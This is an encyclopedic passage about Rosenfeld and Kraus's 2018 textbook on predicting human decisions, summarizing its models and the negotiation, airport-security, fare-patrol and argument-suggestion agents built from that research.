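# Predicting Human Decision-Making: the 2018 book by Ariel Rosenfeld and Sarit Kraus

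## The book, its question and its three kinds of prediction

*Predicting Human Decision-Making: From Prediction to Action* (2018) is a short textbook by the computer scientists Ariel Rosenfeld and Sarit Kraus. It covers how a machine can predict what people will decide, and what the machine should then do. Morgan & Claypool published it on 22 January 2018, and a library catalogue lists it as number 36 in a series of lectures on artificial intelligence and machine learning. Rosenfeld was then a postdoctoral fellow at the Weizmann Institute of Science in Israel. Kraus, who had supervised Rosenfeld's doctorate, was a professor at Bar-Ilan University and also held a post at the University of Maryland. Kraus's list of invited talks includes a tutorial on the same subject at AAAI 2017, a large AI conference.

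Rosenfeld says on the book's web page that it can serve as an introduction for students, researchers and general readers, or as a course text, with slides and more than 60 exercises, some of them in programming. The chapter titles below come from ODBMS.org and the page ranges from the publisher's page. The summaries follow *Ariel Rosenfeld, Sarit Kraus, Predicting Human Decision-Making* (2018), a review in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* by Bo An, a computer scientist at Nanyang Technological University.

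| Chapter | Pages | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Introduction | 1–5 | Why machines should predict people; types of prediction task |
| 2. Utility Maximization Paradigm | 7–19 | Rational choice, alone and against others; its limits |
| 3. Predicting Human Decision-Making | 21–59 | Three kinds of prediction model; collecting data |
| 4. From Human Prediction to Intelligent Agents | 61–85 | Security, negotiation, argumentation, voting, cars, games |
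| 5. Which Model Should I Use? | 87–94 | Choosing a model; ethics |
| 6. Concluding Remarks | 95–96 | Summary and future directions |

The book covers six application domains in 25 pages, about four pages each, so it is more a guide to a research literature, much of it by Kraus and her collaborators, than a full account of any one system.

In the book's *Introduction*, Rosenfeld and Kraus set aside the old question of how people make decisions and promise to address "two more modest questions". The first is how a machine can predict human decisions, and the second is how it can use the prediction to act intelligently. The machine is usually an agent, a computer program that chooses actions towards a goal while dealing with people. In *Predicting Human Decision-Making*, a lecture on the same material at Bolzano, Rosenfeld (2018) favoured prediction over explanation on the practical ground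 that a prediction is easier to validate, since anyone can observe what a person chose without probing how they chose it.

### Rational choice and where people leave it

Chapter 2 begins with a single person choosing under uncertainty. Utility is a number for how much the person values an outcome. An option's expected utility is the sum of its possible outcomes' utilities, each weighted by probability: p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …, where p₁ is the probability of outcome x₁ and u(x₁) is its utility. A rational person chooses the option with the highest expected utility.

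Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, describe a choice between a certain $0 and a coin toss that wins or loses $100. Both options have an expected value of $0, but most people take the certain $0. Expected utility theory can explain this. If winning $100 is worth +100 to someone and losing $100 is worth −150, the toss has an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 150 = −25, so refusing it is rational. But Bourgin and colleagues note that people's wider pattern of choices departs from the theory even when researchers allow for a range of utility functions.

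When several people choose, each one's best move depends on what the others do, and the relevant theory is game theory. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own. Rosenfeld's example is a presidential debate in which each candidate can discuss the issues or throw insults. Suppose the payoffs are these, with candidate A's first:

| | B discusses issues | B insults |
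|---|---|---|
| **A discusses issues** | 0, 0 | −2, +2 |
| **A insults** | +2, −2 | +1, −1 |

Mutual insult is an equilibrium. If only one candidate switched to the issues, that candidate's payoff would fall, from +1 to −2 for A or from −1 to −2 for B, so even B, who loses the debate, has no reason to switch. Some games have no stable pair of fixed choices. For example, if A wins whenever the candidates do the same thing and B wins whenever they differ, the loser always wants to switch. The only equilibrium is for each candidate to choose at random with even odds.

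Real people depart from both ideas. Rosenfeld asked the Bolzano audience to imagine buying $5 popcorn at the cinema. In one version, you open your wallet and find that a $5 bill has fallen out on the way. In the other, you have just bought the popcorn when you bump into a friend and spill it. Either way, you have another $5 and must decide whether to buy popcorn. Both versions leave you $5 poorer, without popcorn, and facing the same purchase, so someone who cares only about money and popcorn should make the same choice in both. A person who would buy after losing the bill but not after the spill is in effect charging the second box to a popcorn budget, and a model based only on money and popcorn will predict one of those two choices incorrectly.

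The lecture also covers the ultimatum game, where people similarly depart from the equilibrium prediction. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other either accepts or rejects the offer, leaving both with nothing. If both care only about money, the second player should accept even the smallest possible amount, and the first should offer no more than that. In experiments, people often give up money by rejecting small offers.

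Rosenfeld lists several causes of such behavior, including sensitivity to context, poor knowledge of one's own preferences, complexity, emotion and weak self-control. The general name for it is bounded rationality, which means that people depart from maximizing expected utility because their knowledge, time, attention and computing ability are limited. Rosenfeld, following the economist Ken Binmore, still expects game theory to predict behavior when the stakes are large enough to override social norms, the game is simple and the players have had practice.

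### Sorting the tasks

Rosenfeld and Kraus classify prediction tasks along four lines, which An summarizes:

- whether the agent collaborates or competes with people
- whether it takes actions or only observes
- how many people it deals with
- whether people's preferences, or the environment, change over time

The first distinction, between conflicting and cooperative settings, is a matter of degree. Rosenfeld and Kraus place security and games at the purely conflicting end and autonomous driving and personal robots at the fully cooperative end, and some of the cases in Rosenfeld's lecture fall in between. A car's climate-control program that advises on settings to save energy serves the driver's interests only in part, since the driver also wants to stay cool. A dating app has to predict both whether the user will like the candidate and whether the candidate will reply.

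The modeling probably depends most on whether the agent acts or only observes, because an agent that acts can change the behavior it is predicting. Drivers react to the presence of police, so a traffic force that sends patrols to the roads where it forecasts accidents also changes how people drive there. Records from before the patrols then become less useful for predicting accidents on those roads.

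### Three kinds of model

An expert-driven model is a prediction formula taken from theory or expert knowledge. Predicting Human Decision-Making lists the main ones in Chapter 3. The simplest is expected utility maximization. In quantal response models, people choose better options more often, but not always. Level-k and cognitive hierarchy models limit how many steps players reason about each other's thinking. A level-1 player responds to someone who does not reason about opponents at all, a level-2 player responds to a level-1 player, and so on. Prospect theory treats outcomes as gains and losses and weights probabilities nonlinearly.

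Such formulas need little data, but they need someone who knows the domain and can express that knowledge in numbers. Rosenfeld considers this a weakness because most behavioral theories supply general criteria that vary with context, without the parameters or mathematical definitions that a program requires. Knowing that shoppers anchor on the first price they see is useful, but a programmer still has to decide how strongly that price affects them. Adding such effects to a formal theory requires further assumptions, each of which could be wrong.

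In the data-driven approach, a machine learns a model from records of people's decisions. In supervised learning, each record has the form "in setting x, person y chose z", and the algorithm looks for a function that fits the records and generalizes to new settings. Unsupervised learning works without the recorded choices and looks for structure, such as clusters of similar people. Chapter 3 also covers reinforcement learning, which learns from rewards, and deep learning.

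The obvious weakness of deep learning is that it needs a lot of data. Rosenfeld told the Bolzano audience that it was neither a "one-size-fits-all" nor an "off-the-shelf" solution, and that records of behavior such as GPS trails and transactions are hard to obtain for many kinds of decision. Bourgin and colleagues explain why psychology has so little data to offer. Participants cost money, people differ so much that a stable estimate for even one problem requires many participants, and researchers who build theories tend to run many small studies instead of one big one. The datasets behind the classic theories often hold a few hundred data points or fewer.

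The other weakness is opacity, which more effort may not cure. Reichman, Peterson and Griffiths (2024), in *Machine Learning for Modeling Human Decisions*, discuss a buyer who looks at yes-or-no attributes of a car, such as whether it is electric, white, or priced under 1,000 euros. Suppose the buyer says yes when enough of the attributes that matter are present. This rule explains the purchase because each attribute either counts or does not. But recovering the rule from a record of choices is NP-hard, so no known method does it in reasonable time when there are many attributes. If each attribute can instead carry any weight, such as 0.37 or −1.2, standard methods quickly find an accurate predictor, but the researcher gets a table of weights rather than a clear list of what the buyer cared about. That loss is tolerable in a book that aims to predict decisions, though it might matter more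 to a psychologist.

A hybrid model combines behavioral theory with machine learning. Rosenfeld describes the task as finding a function f that turns x, a description of the person and the situation, into y, the choice. In his account, machine-learning specialists are the experts on finding f, while behavioral scientists are often the experts on what belongs in x. Each measured property in x is called a feature. For a choice between two gambles, a researcher could draw on a theory of pessimism and add the difference between their worst outcomes as a feature, which a learning algorithm with little data might never find by itself. *Combining psychological models with machine learning* (2012), by Avi Rosenfeld, Zukerman and colleagues including Kraus, had already taken a similar approach.

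Hybrids need data, a theory, and work to combine the two. Bourgin and colleagues point out that breaking a theory into features can take considerable expertise, and that there may be more than one way to do it. Around the time of the book, the evidence for hybrids was also mixed. In *Behavior-Based Machine-Learning* (2016), Noti and colleagues describe a hybrid they entered in a contest to predict choices between gambles. It reproduced all 14 of the known anomalies that the organizers tested for, but it came 14th, behind 13 variants of the organizers' baseline, which was itself a psychological theory. Later hybrids have done better. *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (2025) describes one that predicts such choices more accurately than neural networks trained on extensive data.

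### Getting the data

Suitable records seldom exist, so the builder of a data-driven or hybrid model often has to run experiments. According to An, Chapter 3 covers how to recruit participants, design the experiment and handle imbalanced data, in which one choice is far more common than the others. Imbalance makes raw accuracy a poor guide. If 95 people in 100 accept a default, a model that always predicts acceptance is right 95% of the time but misses all five who refuse, and those may be the people the agent needs to find. Rosenfeld advised the Bolzano audience not to expect 90% accuracy, adding that anyone who reaches it is "probably cheating".

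Modelers must also decide how far to personalize, because a single model for everyone ignores real differences, while a separate model for each person has very little data to learn from. Rosenfeld's lecture includes an experiment by Ziv Epstein, Alex Peysakhovich and Dave Rand that suggests a compromise. They had 1,067 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, each make 20 choices between a selfish option and one that cost them something and helped a stranger. Knowing a worker's past choices greatly improved the predictions. Sorting the workers into three types, according to how often they had cooperated in 15 training decisions, worked about as well as treating every worker as unique. Demographic data barely helped to predict a worker's type, with a best score of 0.54 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Chapter 3 considers tailoring a model to the situation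 as well as to the person.

Transfer learning, the last of the chapter's data topics, means reusing in one domain what a model has learned in another. The lecture gives a modest example from Rosenfeld and Kraus's research on predicting which argument a person will use next. Models using the same features reached 72% accuracy for Mechanical Turk workers and 77% for computer science students, and a model trained on one group could predict the other. The two groups were doing a similar task, so this is much easier than transferring a model from, say, negotiation to driving.

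### Which model to use

In *Which Model Should I Use?*, Rosenfeld and Kraus write that the answer to which method suits a given task is always "It depends". The choice depends on how much data there is, what experts know and the character of the domain. They provide a flow graph, the Predicting Human Decision-making (PHD) graph, as a guide to finding an approach for a new task. According to An, it takes into account whether data are available, whether data from elsewhere would transfer, and whether there is domain knowledge to draw on. An also writes that the graph is based on Rosenfeld and Kraus's years of research experience, but mentions no test of whether people who follow it end up with better models, so it is best read as advice from practitioners.

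Rosenfeld's lecture ends with a sequence of steps for the same problem. These come from the lecture and not from the book's graph, though they cover much of the same ground:

1. Take a "social science crash course". Find out which assumptions earlier work made or validated, and what drives the particular people in question.
2. Look for data, and collect some if there are none. Check that they are reliable, and that the assumptions hold in the real setting as well as in the experiment.
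3. Choose a learning method that suits the data. Watch for rare cases, outliers, effects of time, and overfitting, where a model memorizes its examples and fails on new ones.
4. Improve the model with more data, added rules of thumb or a hybrid approach.
5. Put the prediction into an agent and test the agent.

The book's second question comes up in the fifth step. Rosenfeld holds that a prediction model is only as good as the performance of the agent that uses it, and that a mediocre model may be enough. An accurate forecast can also leave the agent with nothing helpful to do. Rosenfeld and Kraus adapt Mark Twain to make the point in *From Human Prediction to Intelligent Agents*: "intelligent action speaks louder than predictions but not nearly as often." A better accuracy score is therefore not enough to decide which model to use. Whether to use one at all depends on more than its usefulness,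 and in *Concluding Remarks* Rosenfeld and Kraus call the prediction of human decisions "both widely beneficial and deeply problematic".

### Reception

An's two-page review is favorable and contains no criticism. An knew of no other recent book devoted entirely to the subject, found this one accessible to readers with only a basic familiarity with AI, and recommended it for courses and seminars. An also reports that Rosenfeld and Kraus predicted that deep learning would open up new applications and that more observational data would allow better personalization.

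The book had 58 citations in the Scopus database by March 2026, according to Bar-Ilan University's record. Bourgin and colleagues cite it twice, once for the idea that good models of human choice can help build agents better aligned with human preferences, and once as an example of using machine learning to improve prediction. *Predicting Strategic Behavior from Free Text* (2020) cites it for automated negotiators that use predictions of human choice. Reichman and colleagues, writing in the psychology journal *Decision*, cite it as an example of computer science's growing interest in learning from large sets of human choices. All are passing references, usually in a list with other works, and none discusses the three-way division of models or the flow graph.

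## Agents that negotiate with people and guard airports

By the time the book appeared, Kraus had spent well over a decade building agents that deal with people. Several relied purely on game theory at first but later moved away from it. Kraus surveys these agents in *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) and reports that an equilibrium strategy alone did badly against people in most of the settings. Those failures probably did much to shape the book's view that an agent needs to predict what people will actually do.

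### From the fishing dispute to NegoChat

In March 1995 a Canadian patrol vessel fired on and captured a Spanish trawler in a dispute over turbot. Kraus, Hoz-Weiss and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving crises through automated bilateral negotiations*, turned the dispute into a game in which both sides know all the payoffs. Canada and Spain negotiate a total catch of between 1 and 54 tons, along with side issues such as how many Spanish ships Canada will pay to remove. Either country can walk out and use force, with uncertain results. If the deadline passes without a deal, the status quo continues.

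A program can work out rational play by starting at the deadline and reasoning backwards. It finds the agreement each side would propose in the last period, uses that to find what each would accept in the period before, and so on. This produces a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each side's strategy is still its best reply to the other's from any point in the negotiation onwards. When the agent played this strategy in preliminary experiments, the human negotiators became frustrated and often reached no agreement. Kraus blames the agent's inflexibility. The equilibrium agreement did not change as time passed, so the agent never compromised.

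The repaired agent, EQH, kept the equilibrium as its starting point and added hand-made heuristics:

- It assumed that people would keep their promises, including ones that a purely self-interested player would break.
- It opened with a demand beyond its real target, to leave room for bargaining.
- It accepted offers somewhat below its target, up to a margin that its owner chose beforehand.
- It treated threats as a sign that the other side might walk out, and walked out first if that was better than being left.

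Kraus and colleagues ran 45 negotiations with computer science students, who could earn extra points on their course grade. As Spain, the agent EQH averaged 808 points against 669 for people in the same role, a significant difference. As Canada it averaged 554 against 595, which was not significant. (The 2016 survey reports that EQH scored higher in both roles, but these figures contradict it.) Some of the agent's advantage came from agreements that were better for both sides. Removing 20 ships rather than none gained Canada 45 points and Spain 100. EQH's agreements always removed the full 20, while pairs of students agreed to remove only 13.5 on average.

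EQH relied on hand-designed rules and on both sides knowing each other's payoffs. Its successor, QOAgent, negotiated with opponents whose preferences were private. In one scenario the two sides were England and Zimbabwe, negotiating a tobacco treaty, and in the other they were an employer and a successful job candidate. Kraus and the other developers again computed an equilibrium, but this time they did not try it on people because they expected people to refuse its offers. Those offers would have given the other side much less than people were getting from each other.

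QOAgent looked instead for offers that were good for itself and reasonable for its opponent. It ranked offers qualitatively and used a maximin rule, which picks the option with the best worst case. After each move it updated its estimate of which of a few types of negotiator it was facing. It outscored people, but the difference was significant only when it played England or the job candidate. *An Automated Agent for Bilateral Negotiations with Bounded Rational Agents* (Wilkenfeld, Barry and colleagues, 2006) had reported the same result, significant for only one side, from a test in a single domain. Kraus attributes part of the advantage to arithmetic. The agent judged an offer by its value and the loss from delay, while people seemed to give more weight to what the offer was about.

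KBAgent extended QOAgent by using a fairly small database of other people's past negotiations to estimate how likely people were to accept a given proposal and what they might propose themselves. It negotiated with each person only once, so it had to rely on what people in general do. KBAgent scored higher than QOAgent and did significantly better than people in both roles. Of the changes in this series, this one is the best evidence for the book's approach, because the scenarios stayed the same and the main addition was a learned prediction.

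All these agents communicated through menus or a structured language. When the developers gave KBAgent a module that translated free text, it scored relatively low. People who negotiate by chat tend to settle one issue at a time, but KBAgent kept proposing complete deals. NegoChat opens with a complete offer as an anchor, then goes through the issues one by one. It orders them by how urgent people typically find them, following aspiration adaptation theory, a theory of bounded rationality.

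In the job scenario, NegoChat reached agreements faster than the chat version of KBAgent, and on better terms for itself. But people did better against KBAgent, so NegoChat gained partly by leaving its opponents with less, and the combined score did not improve significantly. Kraus lists NegoChat as significantly better than people in both roles, although the experiment described in the survey compares it only with KBAgent.

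NegoChat's reliance on heuristics and on data from Israel and Egypt also meant that running it elsewhere took a lot of time and effort. An equilibrium agent needs only the new payoffs and rules, which is an advantage if people will cooperate with it.

### Guarding terminals

Los Angeles International Airport has eight terminals and eight inbound roads, and too few officers and dogs to cover them all. An attacker could find the gaps in a fixed schedule by watching it. In 2007 the airport began using a program called ARMOR to randomize its road checkpoints and dog patrols. ARMOR treats the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other observes it before choosing. The police set the probability of guarding each place. The attacker can learn those probabilities by watching and then pick one target, but can't know where the patrols will be on a particular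 day.

Rosenfeld's lecture has a version with two terminals and one patrol. The police payoff comes first:

| | Attack on terminal 1 | Attack on terminal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Police guard terminal 1** | 5, −3 | −1, 1 |
| **Police guard terminal 2** | −5, 5 | 2, −1 |

Suppose the police guard terminal 1 with probability p. Attacking terminal 1 is then worth −3p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 8p to the attacker, and attacking terminal 2 is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. These are equal when p = 0.6, so the attacker is indifferent between the terminals at that probability. The police would prefer an attack on terminal 1, where their expected payoff is 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 5 = 1, to an attack on terminal 2, where it is only −0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 0.2.

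If the attacker breaks the tie in the police's favor, the police get 1. The police could induce that choice by guarding terminal 1 very slightly less often, which would make it the attacker's better target. But the attacker would have to notice a tiny difference and always act on it. In *Improving Resource Allocation Strategies Against Human Adversaries in Security Games*, Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013) point out that ARMOR assumed a perfectly rational attacker, and they warn that this assumption could make such systems less effective against real people.

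Quantal response replaces the perfect attacker with one who chooses better targets more often. If Uⱼ is the attacker's expected utility from target j, the probability of an attack on j is

qⱼ = exp(λUⱼ) / [exp(λU₁) + exp(λU₂) + … + exp(λUₙ)]

where n is the number of targets. The parameter λ measures how sensitive the attacker is to differences in utility. At λ = 0 the attacker picks at random, and as λ grows the choice approaches perfect rationality. For example, suppose three targets are worth 1.5, 2.5 and 5. With λ = 0.76, a value that researchers had estimated from an earlier experiment, the attacker chooses them about 6%, 12% and 82% of the time.

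At p = 0.6 the attacker expects the same payoff from either terminal, so a quantal responder chooses each half the time and the police's expected payoff is (1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6. Police who knew that λ was 0.76 could raise this only to about 0.64, by guarding terminal 1 with probability 0.64. A perfectly rational attacker would respond to those odds by always choosing terminal 2, leaving the police with 0.08, so the police would risk losing much more by relying on the model than they could gain.

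Wright and Leyton-Brown (2017) note in *Predicting human behavior in unrepeated, simultaneous-move games* that multiplying all the payoffs in a game by a constant changes what quantal response predicts. An estimate of λ therefore cannot be reused without adjustment in a game with payoffs on another scale.

Level-k models start with a level-0 player who chooses at random, and a player at each higher level gives the best reply to a player one level below. They are less relevant at an airport, where the attacker has already seen the odds that each target is guarded, than in games where both players move at once. For those games, Wright and Leyton-Brown compared five behavioral models on ten sets of experimental data, scoring each model on choices it had not been fitted to. The behavioral models predicted people's choices better than equilibrium did. The best of the five combined quantal response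 with level-k, which suggests that noisy choice and shallow reasoning are separate limitations.

### Learning what attackers care about

Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, kept the quantal formula but changed the utility inside it. Their model, subjective utility quantal response (SUQR), replaces expected utility with a weighted sum:

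Uⱼ = w₁xⱼ + w₂Rⱼ + w₃Pⱼ

Here xⱼ is the probability of capture at target j, Rⱼ is the attacker's reward for success and Pⱼ is the penalty for being caught. They set λ to 1 and learned the weights from data, so the model is a hybrid. It is strange as a theory of rational choice, because the penalty has the same weight whether a target has no guards or many. It may still describe someone who glances at the three numbers and forms an impression.

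The weights came from 33 people playing 10 games with eight targets and three guards. They were −9.85 for capture probability, 0.37 for reward and 0.15 for penalty, with rewards and penalties on a scale from −10 to 10. With these weights, raising the chance of capture by 10 percentage points deters an attacker about as much as cutting the reward by 2.7 points. SUQR's predictions were statistically consistent with people's choices in 51% of a separate test set of 100 payoff structures, compared with 8% for ordinary quantal response.

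Better predictions do not guarantee better patrols, so Nguyen and colleagues also compared the defenses. The main rival was MATCH, an algorithm that limits how much the defender can lose when the attacker makes a mistake, but does not predict the attacker's choice. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk played the attacker in 22 payoff structures, and the SUQR defense did significantly better in 13 and significantly worse in one. Its lead shrank to five against three when the researchers improved MATCH with SUQR's utility function and a tuned parameter. They had picked payoff structures in which the competing algorithms recommended noticeably different patrols, so these counts don't measure how often the choice of algorithm matters.

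They then recruited 27 current and former members of an Israeli Intelligence Corps unit. These experts were closer to rational than the Mechanical Turk workers, with an estimated λ of 0.91 against 0.77, but still far from perfectly rational. Against them, the SUQR defense outscored one designed for a perfectly rational attacker in all 22 structures, significantly so in 19. It did less well against MATCH, with six significant wins and three losses, though it was still using weights learned from the Mechanical Turk workers. In a larger game with 24 targets, SUQR had eight wins and three losses against MATCH with the old weights, and 11 wins and one loss with new weights learned from 388 choices.

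Attackers who come back are harder to predict. In *A Game of Thrones* (Kar, Fang and colleagues, 2015), Mechanical Turk workers played poachers in a park of 25 cells with nine rangers. They returned for five rounds, and in each they saw a map of the odds of meeting a ranger and chose a cell for a snare. The rangers started with a maximin strategy, which needs no data about poachers. Each model then learned from the rounds so far and set the next patrols. An average of 38 people per model completed all five rounds.

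The fitted SUQR model at first gave capture probability a positive weight, which implied that poachers preferred cells where they were more likely to be caught. A defender who believed this would guard the same cells every time and leave the others open. Kar and colleagues fixed the problem by letting the model transform the probabilities. Players underweighted low and medium probabilities and overweighted high ones, the opposite of what prospect theory predicts.

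Even with this correction, all the existing learned models did significantly worse than maximin in the second round. In one park the rangers' average score was −5.26 with SUQR and −0.18 with maximin. The poachers had seen only a narrow range of patrol odds, so more data of the same kind would not have helped much. The poachers were also learning, as about 75% of those who had succeeded chose a similar cell in the next round, compared with 52% of those who had failed.

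Kar and colleagues built a model called SHARP around these observations. In the model, a cell becomes more attractive if poachers have succeeded in similar ones, though this adjustment counts for less in early rounds. SHARP beat the other models in every round after the first, and scored −0.10 in that difficult second round. Its margin over maximin there was small, and maximin looks like a sensible starting point for a ranger service with no data, because losing many animals while a model learns could be irreversible.

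### The test on the Los Angeles Metro

Researchers can't run a controlled trial with real terrorists, so the best field evidence comes from fare evasion. The Los Angeles Metro used patrols instead of gates to check tickets. Delle Fave, Jiang and colleagues tested patrol schedules on its Blue Line over 21 weekdays in 2013 (*Game-Theoretic Security Patrolling with Dynamic Execution Uncertainty*, 2014). A team of two officers followed game-theoretic schedules on 11 days and random ones on 10, without knowing which was which. A phone app gave them a new plan whenever an arrest or a citation delayed them.

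The game-theoretic schedules produced 15.52 captures (warnings, citations and arrests) per 30 minutes, against 9.55 for the random schedules. Officers could override a schedule they thought unproductive, and did so on eight of the ten random days but on none of the game-theoretic days. The random schedules therefore produced fewer captures even with help from the officers' judgment.

This is good evidence for planning patrols by algorithm, but it is little evidence about predicting people. Delle Fave and colleagues acknowledge that riders had no time to learn the odds, so the trial in effect compared a maximin schedule with random ones. Officers checked 96.77 passengers per half hour under the game-theoretic schedules and 60.85 under the random ones. On those averages, they caught about 16 people per 100 checked in both cases. The advantage came almost entirely from sending officers where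 they could check more people. The trial did not test the obvious alternative of posting officers at the busiest stations, which might have done as well until riders noticed.

The evidence from a counter-terrorism exercise on the same transit system is weaker. Delle Fave, Brown and colleagues (2014), in *Security Games in the Field*, had 23 teams patrol ten stations, first with schedules made by people and then with game-theoretic ones. Observers rated security higher with the game-theoretic schedules on 11 of 12 questions. But the teams had already practiced for one session, and the ratings measured how secure the stations seemed.

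### When does equilibrium play work?

Some of Kraus's results favor equilibrium strategies. In the contract game, two service providers compete by repeatedly offering to exchange resources with one customer, who gains a lot by reaching a goal on a board. An agent playing the customer's equilibrium strategy scored significantly higher than people in that role in the United States, Israel and China. The agent asked for a lot, and people agreed. This surprised Kraus, who had tried many equilibrium agents without such a result. She suggests that competition between the providers made them accept terms they would otherwise have refused.

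The equilibrium agent lost to people when it played the service provider. It assumed that customers would reach their goal whenever they had the resources, but human customers sometimes failed to. The developers made the agent more risk-averse and added a probability that the customer would fail, estimated separately for each country. The new version beat people in all three countries, so a very crude prediction can be enough.

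In a persuasion game, an agent tries to influence a person's decision by choosing which true information to reveal. One agent assumed a rational listener, and another used a quantal response model with learned weights. The agent with the learned model did significantly better when people were choosing a road, but had no significant advantage in a game about selling sandwiches. Kraus suspects that people find it easier to maximize money, as in the sandwich game, than a score based on travel time.

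Kraus offers a general hypothesis: equilibrium strategies do better in security and persuasion games because the person makes only one choice, whereas a negotiator makes many. The cases fit it only loosely:

| Setting | Person's choices | How equilibrium play did |
|---|---|---|
| Fishing dispute | Many | Often no agreement |
| Contract game, agent as customer | Many | Beat people |
| Contract game, agent as provider | Many | Lost to people |
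| Airport game against experts | One | Worse than the SUQR defense |
| Road choice | One | Worse than the learned model |
| Sandwich selling | One | About as good as the learned model |

If the hypothesis means that one-choice settings make a behavioral model unnecessary, the airport and road games are evidence against it. So is the ultimatum game, where the second player also makes only one choice and people still reject small offers. The customer's success in the contract game is an exception in the other direction. Competition may explain that case better than the number of choices does, but one game is weak evidence.

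Kraus acknowledges that modeling the other player's limitations helps even in security games, and a more modest version of the hypothesis holds up better. When a person makes one choice, the designer can keep the game-theoretic calculation and change only the formula for that choice. This takes little data; SUQR used data from 33 players. Negotiation requires much more. SIGAL, a learning agent for games in which players may reveal private information before they bargain, had to predict what people would reveal, offer and accept. It outscored both people and equilibrium agents. Its developers could adapt it to similar games without new data, but they had to collect data again for a completely new setting.

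## An agent that suggests arguments in a discussion

*Providing Arguments in Discussions on the Basis of the Prediction of Human Argumentative Behavior* (Rosenfeld and Kraus, 2016) describes agents that follow a discussion between two people and suggest to one of them what to say next. Unlike agents that negotiate or plan patrols, these agents help a user rather than act against an opponent. With more than 1,000 participants, Rosenfeld and Kraus first looked for a way to predict a speaker's next argument and then tested whether the predictions made good suggestions. The predictions were fairly accurate, but on their own they made rather poor suggestions.

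### The theory and the car

In argumentation theory, a discussion is a network of arguments that attack or support one another. An argument is "justified", roughly, if it belongs to a group of arguments that don't attack each other and can answer every attack from outside. This is a standard for judging arguments, but a programmer might hope that it also predicts which ones people use.

In one of the study's scenarios, a couple is discussing whether to buy an SUV. One spouse says they should, and the other says it is too expensive. Participants took the first spouse's place and chose one of four replies:

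| Reply | Place in the network | Justified? |
|---|---|---|
| Banks offer good car loans | Attacks "too expensive" | No |
| Interest on car loans will be high | Attacks the loan argument | Yes |
| SUVs are very safe | Supports buying | Yes |
| Taxes on SUVs are high | Supports "too expensive" | Yes |

The loan argument fails because the point about interest attacks it and nothing in the network attacks that point. Yet the loan argument was the most popular reply, with 37% of the choices. Another 35% went to the argument about taxes, which helps the other spouse's case. Both replies are about cost, the last topic mentioned, so people seem to have cared more about staying on the subject than about logical strength. In the theory, the interest rate also counts against the loan before anyone mentions it, but a real speaker may not have thought of it.

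Participants answered six such scenarios and chose a justified reply 67.3% of the time. Every scenario had more than one justified reply, so someone using the theory to predict a choice would have to pick one of them, with an expected accuracy of 32%. Guessing at random gives 25%, and always naming the most popular reply gives 43%.

The theory did no better with real discussions. Rosenfeld and Kraus analyzed transcripts of 64 American phone calls about capital punishment and trial by jury, and online chats in which 144 Israeli students discussed flu vaccination using a list of 40 arguments. *Providing Arguments in Discussions Based on the Prediction of Human Argumentative Behavior* (Rosenfeld and Kraus, 2015), an earlier version of the study, reports that 40% to 50% of the available arguments were justified, depending on the topic. Speakers used justified arguments about as often as they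 would have by picking at random.

The theory's mildest requirement is that speakers not contradict themselves, yet 22% of them did. Some of these people may have reasonably changed their minds or conceded a point. These results make argumentation theory a poor basis for predicting what people will say, though they don't refute it as an account of good reasoning.

### Learning what people say next

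The data-driven model still uses the theory, but only as one source of features. The first feature is an argument's strength, on a scale from −1 to 1:

strength = 1/(1 + A) − 1/(1 + S)

A is the sum of (v + 1)/2 over all attackers, where v is each attacker's own strength. S is the same sum over the supporters. The point about interest has no attackers or supporters, so its strength is 1 − 1 = 0. It is the loan's only attacker, so the loan has A = (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5 and a strength of 1/1.5 − 1 = −0.33.

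The next feature is relevance, measured as the number of links from an argument to the last one spoken or to the question under discussion. For example, the loan argument is one link from "too expensive". The model also records whether an argument supports what the speaker has already said, because people tend to favor evidence that confirms their beliefs.

The model describes the speaker by averaging these measurements over the arguments the person has used so far and estimating which side they are on. For conversations, it also includes each person's last two arguments and who spoke last.

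In the questionnaire, the model's accuracy depended mostly on how many of a person's earlier choices it had to learn from. With one, it predicted 42% of the Mechanical Turk workers' choices, about the same as always naming the most popular reply. With five, it predicted 72% of them. Distance from the last argument was the most informative feature for both the American workers and the Israeli students.

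Arguments are harder to predict in real conversations because speakers can choose from 20 to 40 of them instead of four. Rosenfeld and Kraus therefore counted a prediction as correct if the speaker's next argument was among the model's top three. On capital punishment, which had 30 possible arguments, accuracy was between 71% and 76%, depending on how far into the conversation the predictions began. Three random guesses would include the right argument 10% of the time.

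Rosenfeld and Kraus also report a score that gives 1 point for ranking the argument the person actually used first, 1/2 for ranking it second, 1/3 for third, and so on. The model averaged 0.48 on capital punishment, so despite the 76% figure, its first guess was right at most 48% of the time. A simple baseline, based only on which argument tends to follow which, scored 0.36.

Some of the correct predictions were also easy to make. When a speaker made several points in a row, each new one always supported the one before, and accuracy rose to about 90%. Top-three accuracy still suits an agent that displays three suggestions, though it only measures whether people would have made those arguments anyway.

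The model could carry over between groups of people, but transfer learning between topics failed. Rosenfeld and Kraus had 150 people hold three discussions a month apart, on compulsory voting, gambling and flu vaccination, and tried to predict each person's arguments on one topic from their discussions of the other two. Top-three accuracy was 12%, even though the researchers had tuned part of the method on the same conversations they used to test it. Simply naming the three arguments closest to the last one, with no training, was right 57% of the time.

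### From prediction to suggestion

An agent adds little if it suggests only what its user was about to say, but if it suggests only surprising arguments, the user may not believe them or be able to fit them into the conversation. Rosenfeld and Kraus built nine agents to test different solutions to this problem. One of them, the Predictive and Relevance-based Heuristic (PRH), suggests the two arguments the user is most likely to make, according to the model, plus the remaining argument closest to the last one spoken.

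Each agent took part in 17 chats about flu vaccination, for a total of 153 chats and 306 people. Only one person in each pair had an agent, which showed three suggestions after every argument. To use a suggestion, that person had to type it out rather than click on it. A human expert behind the scenes matched what people typed to the list of 40 arguments, because software could not yet do this reliably.

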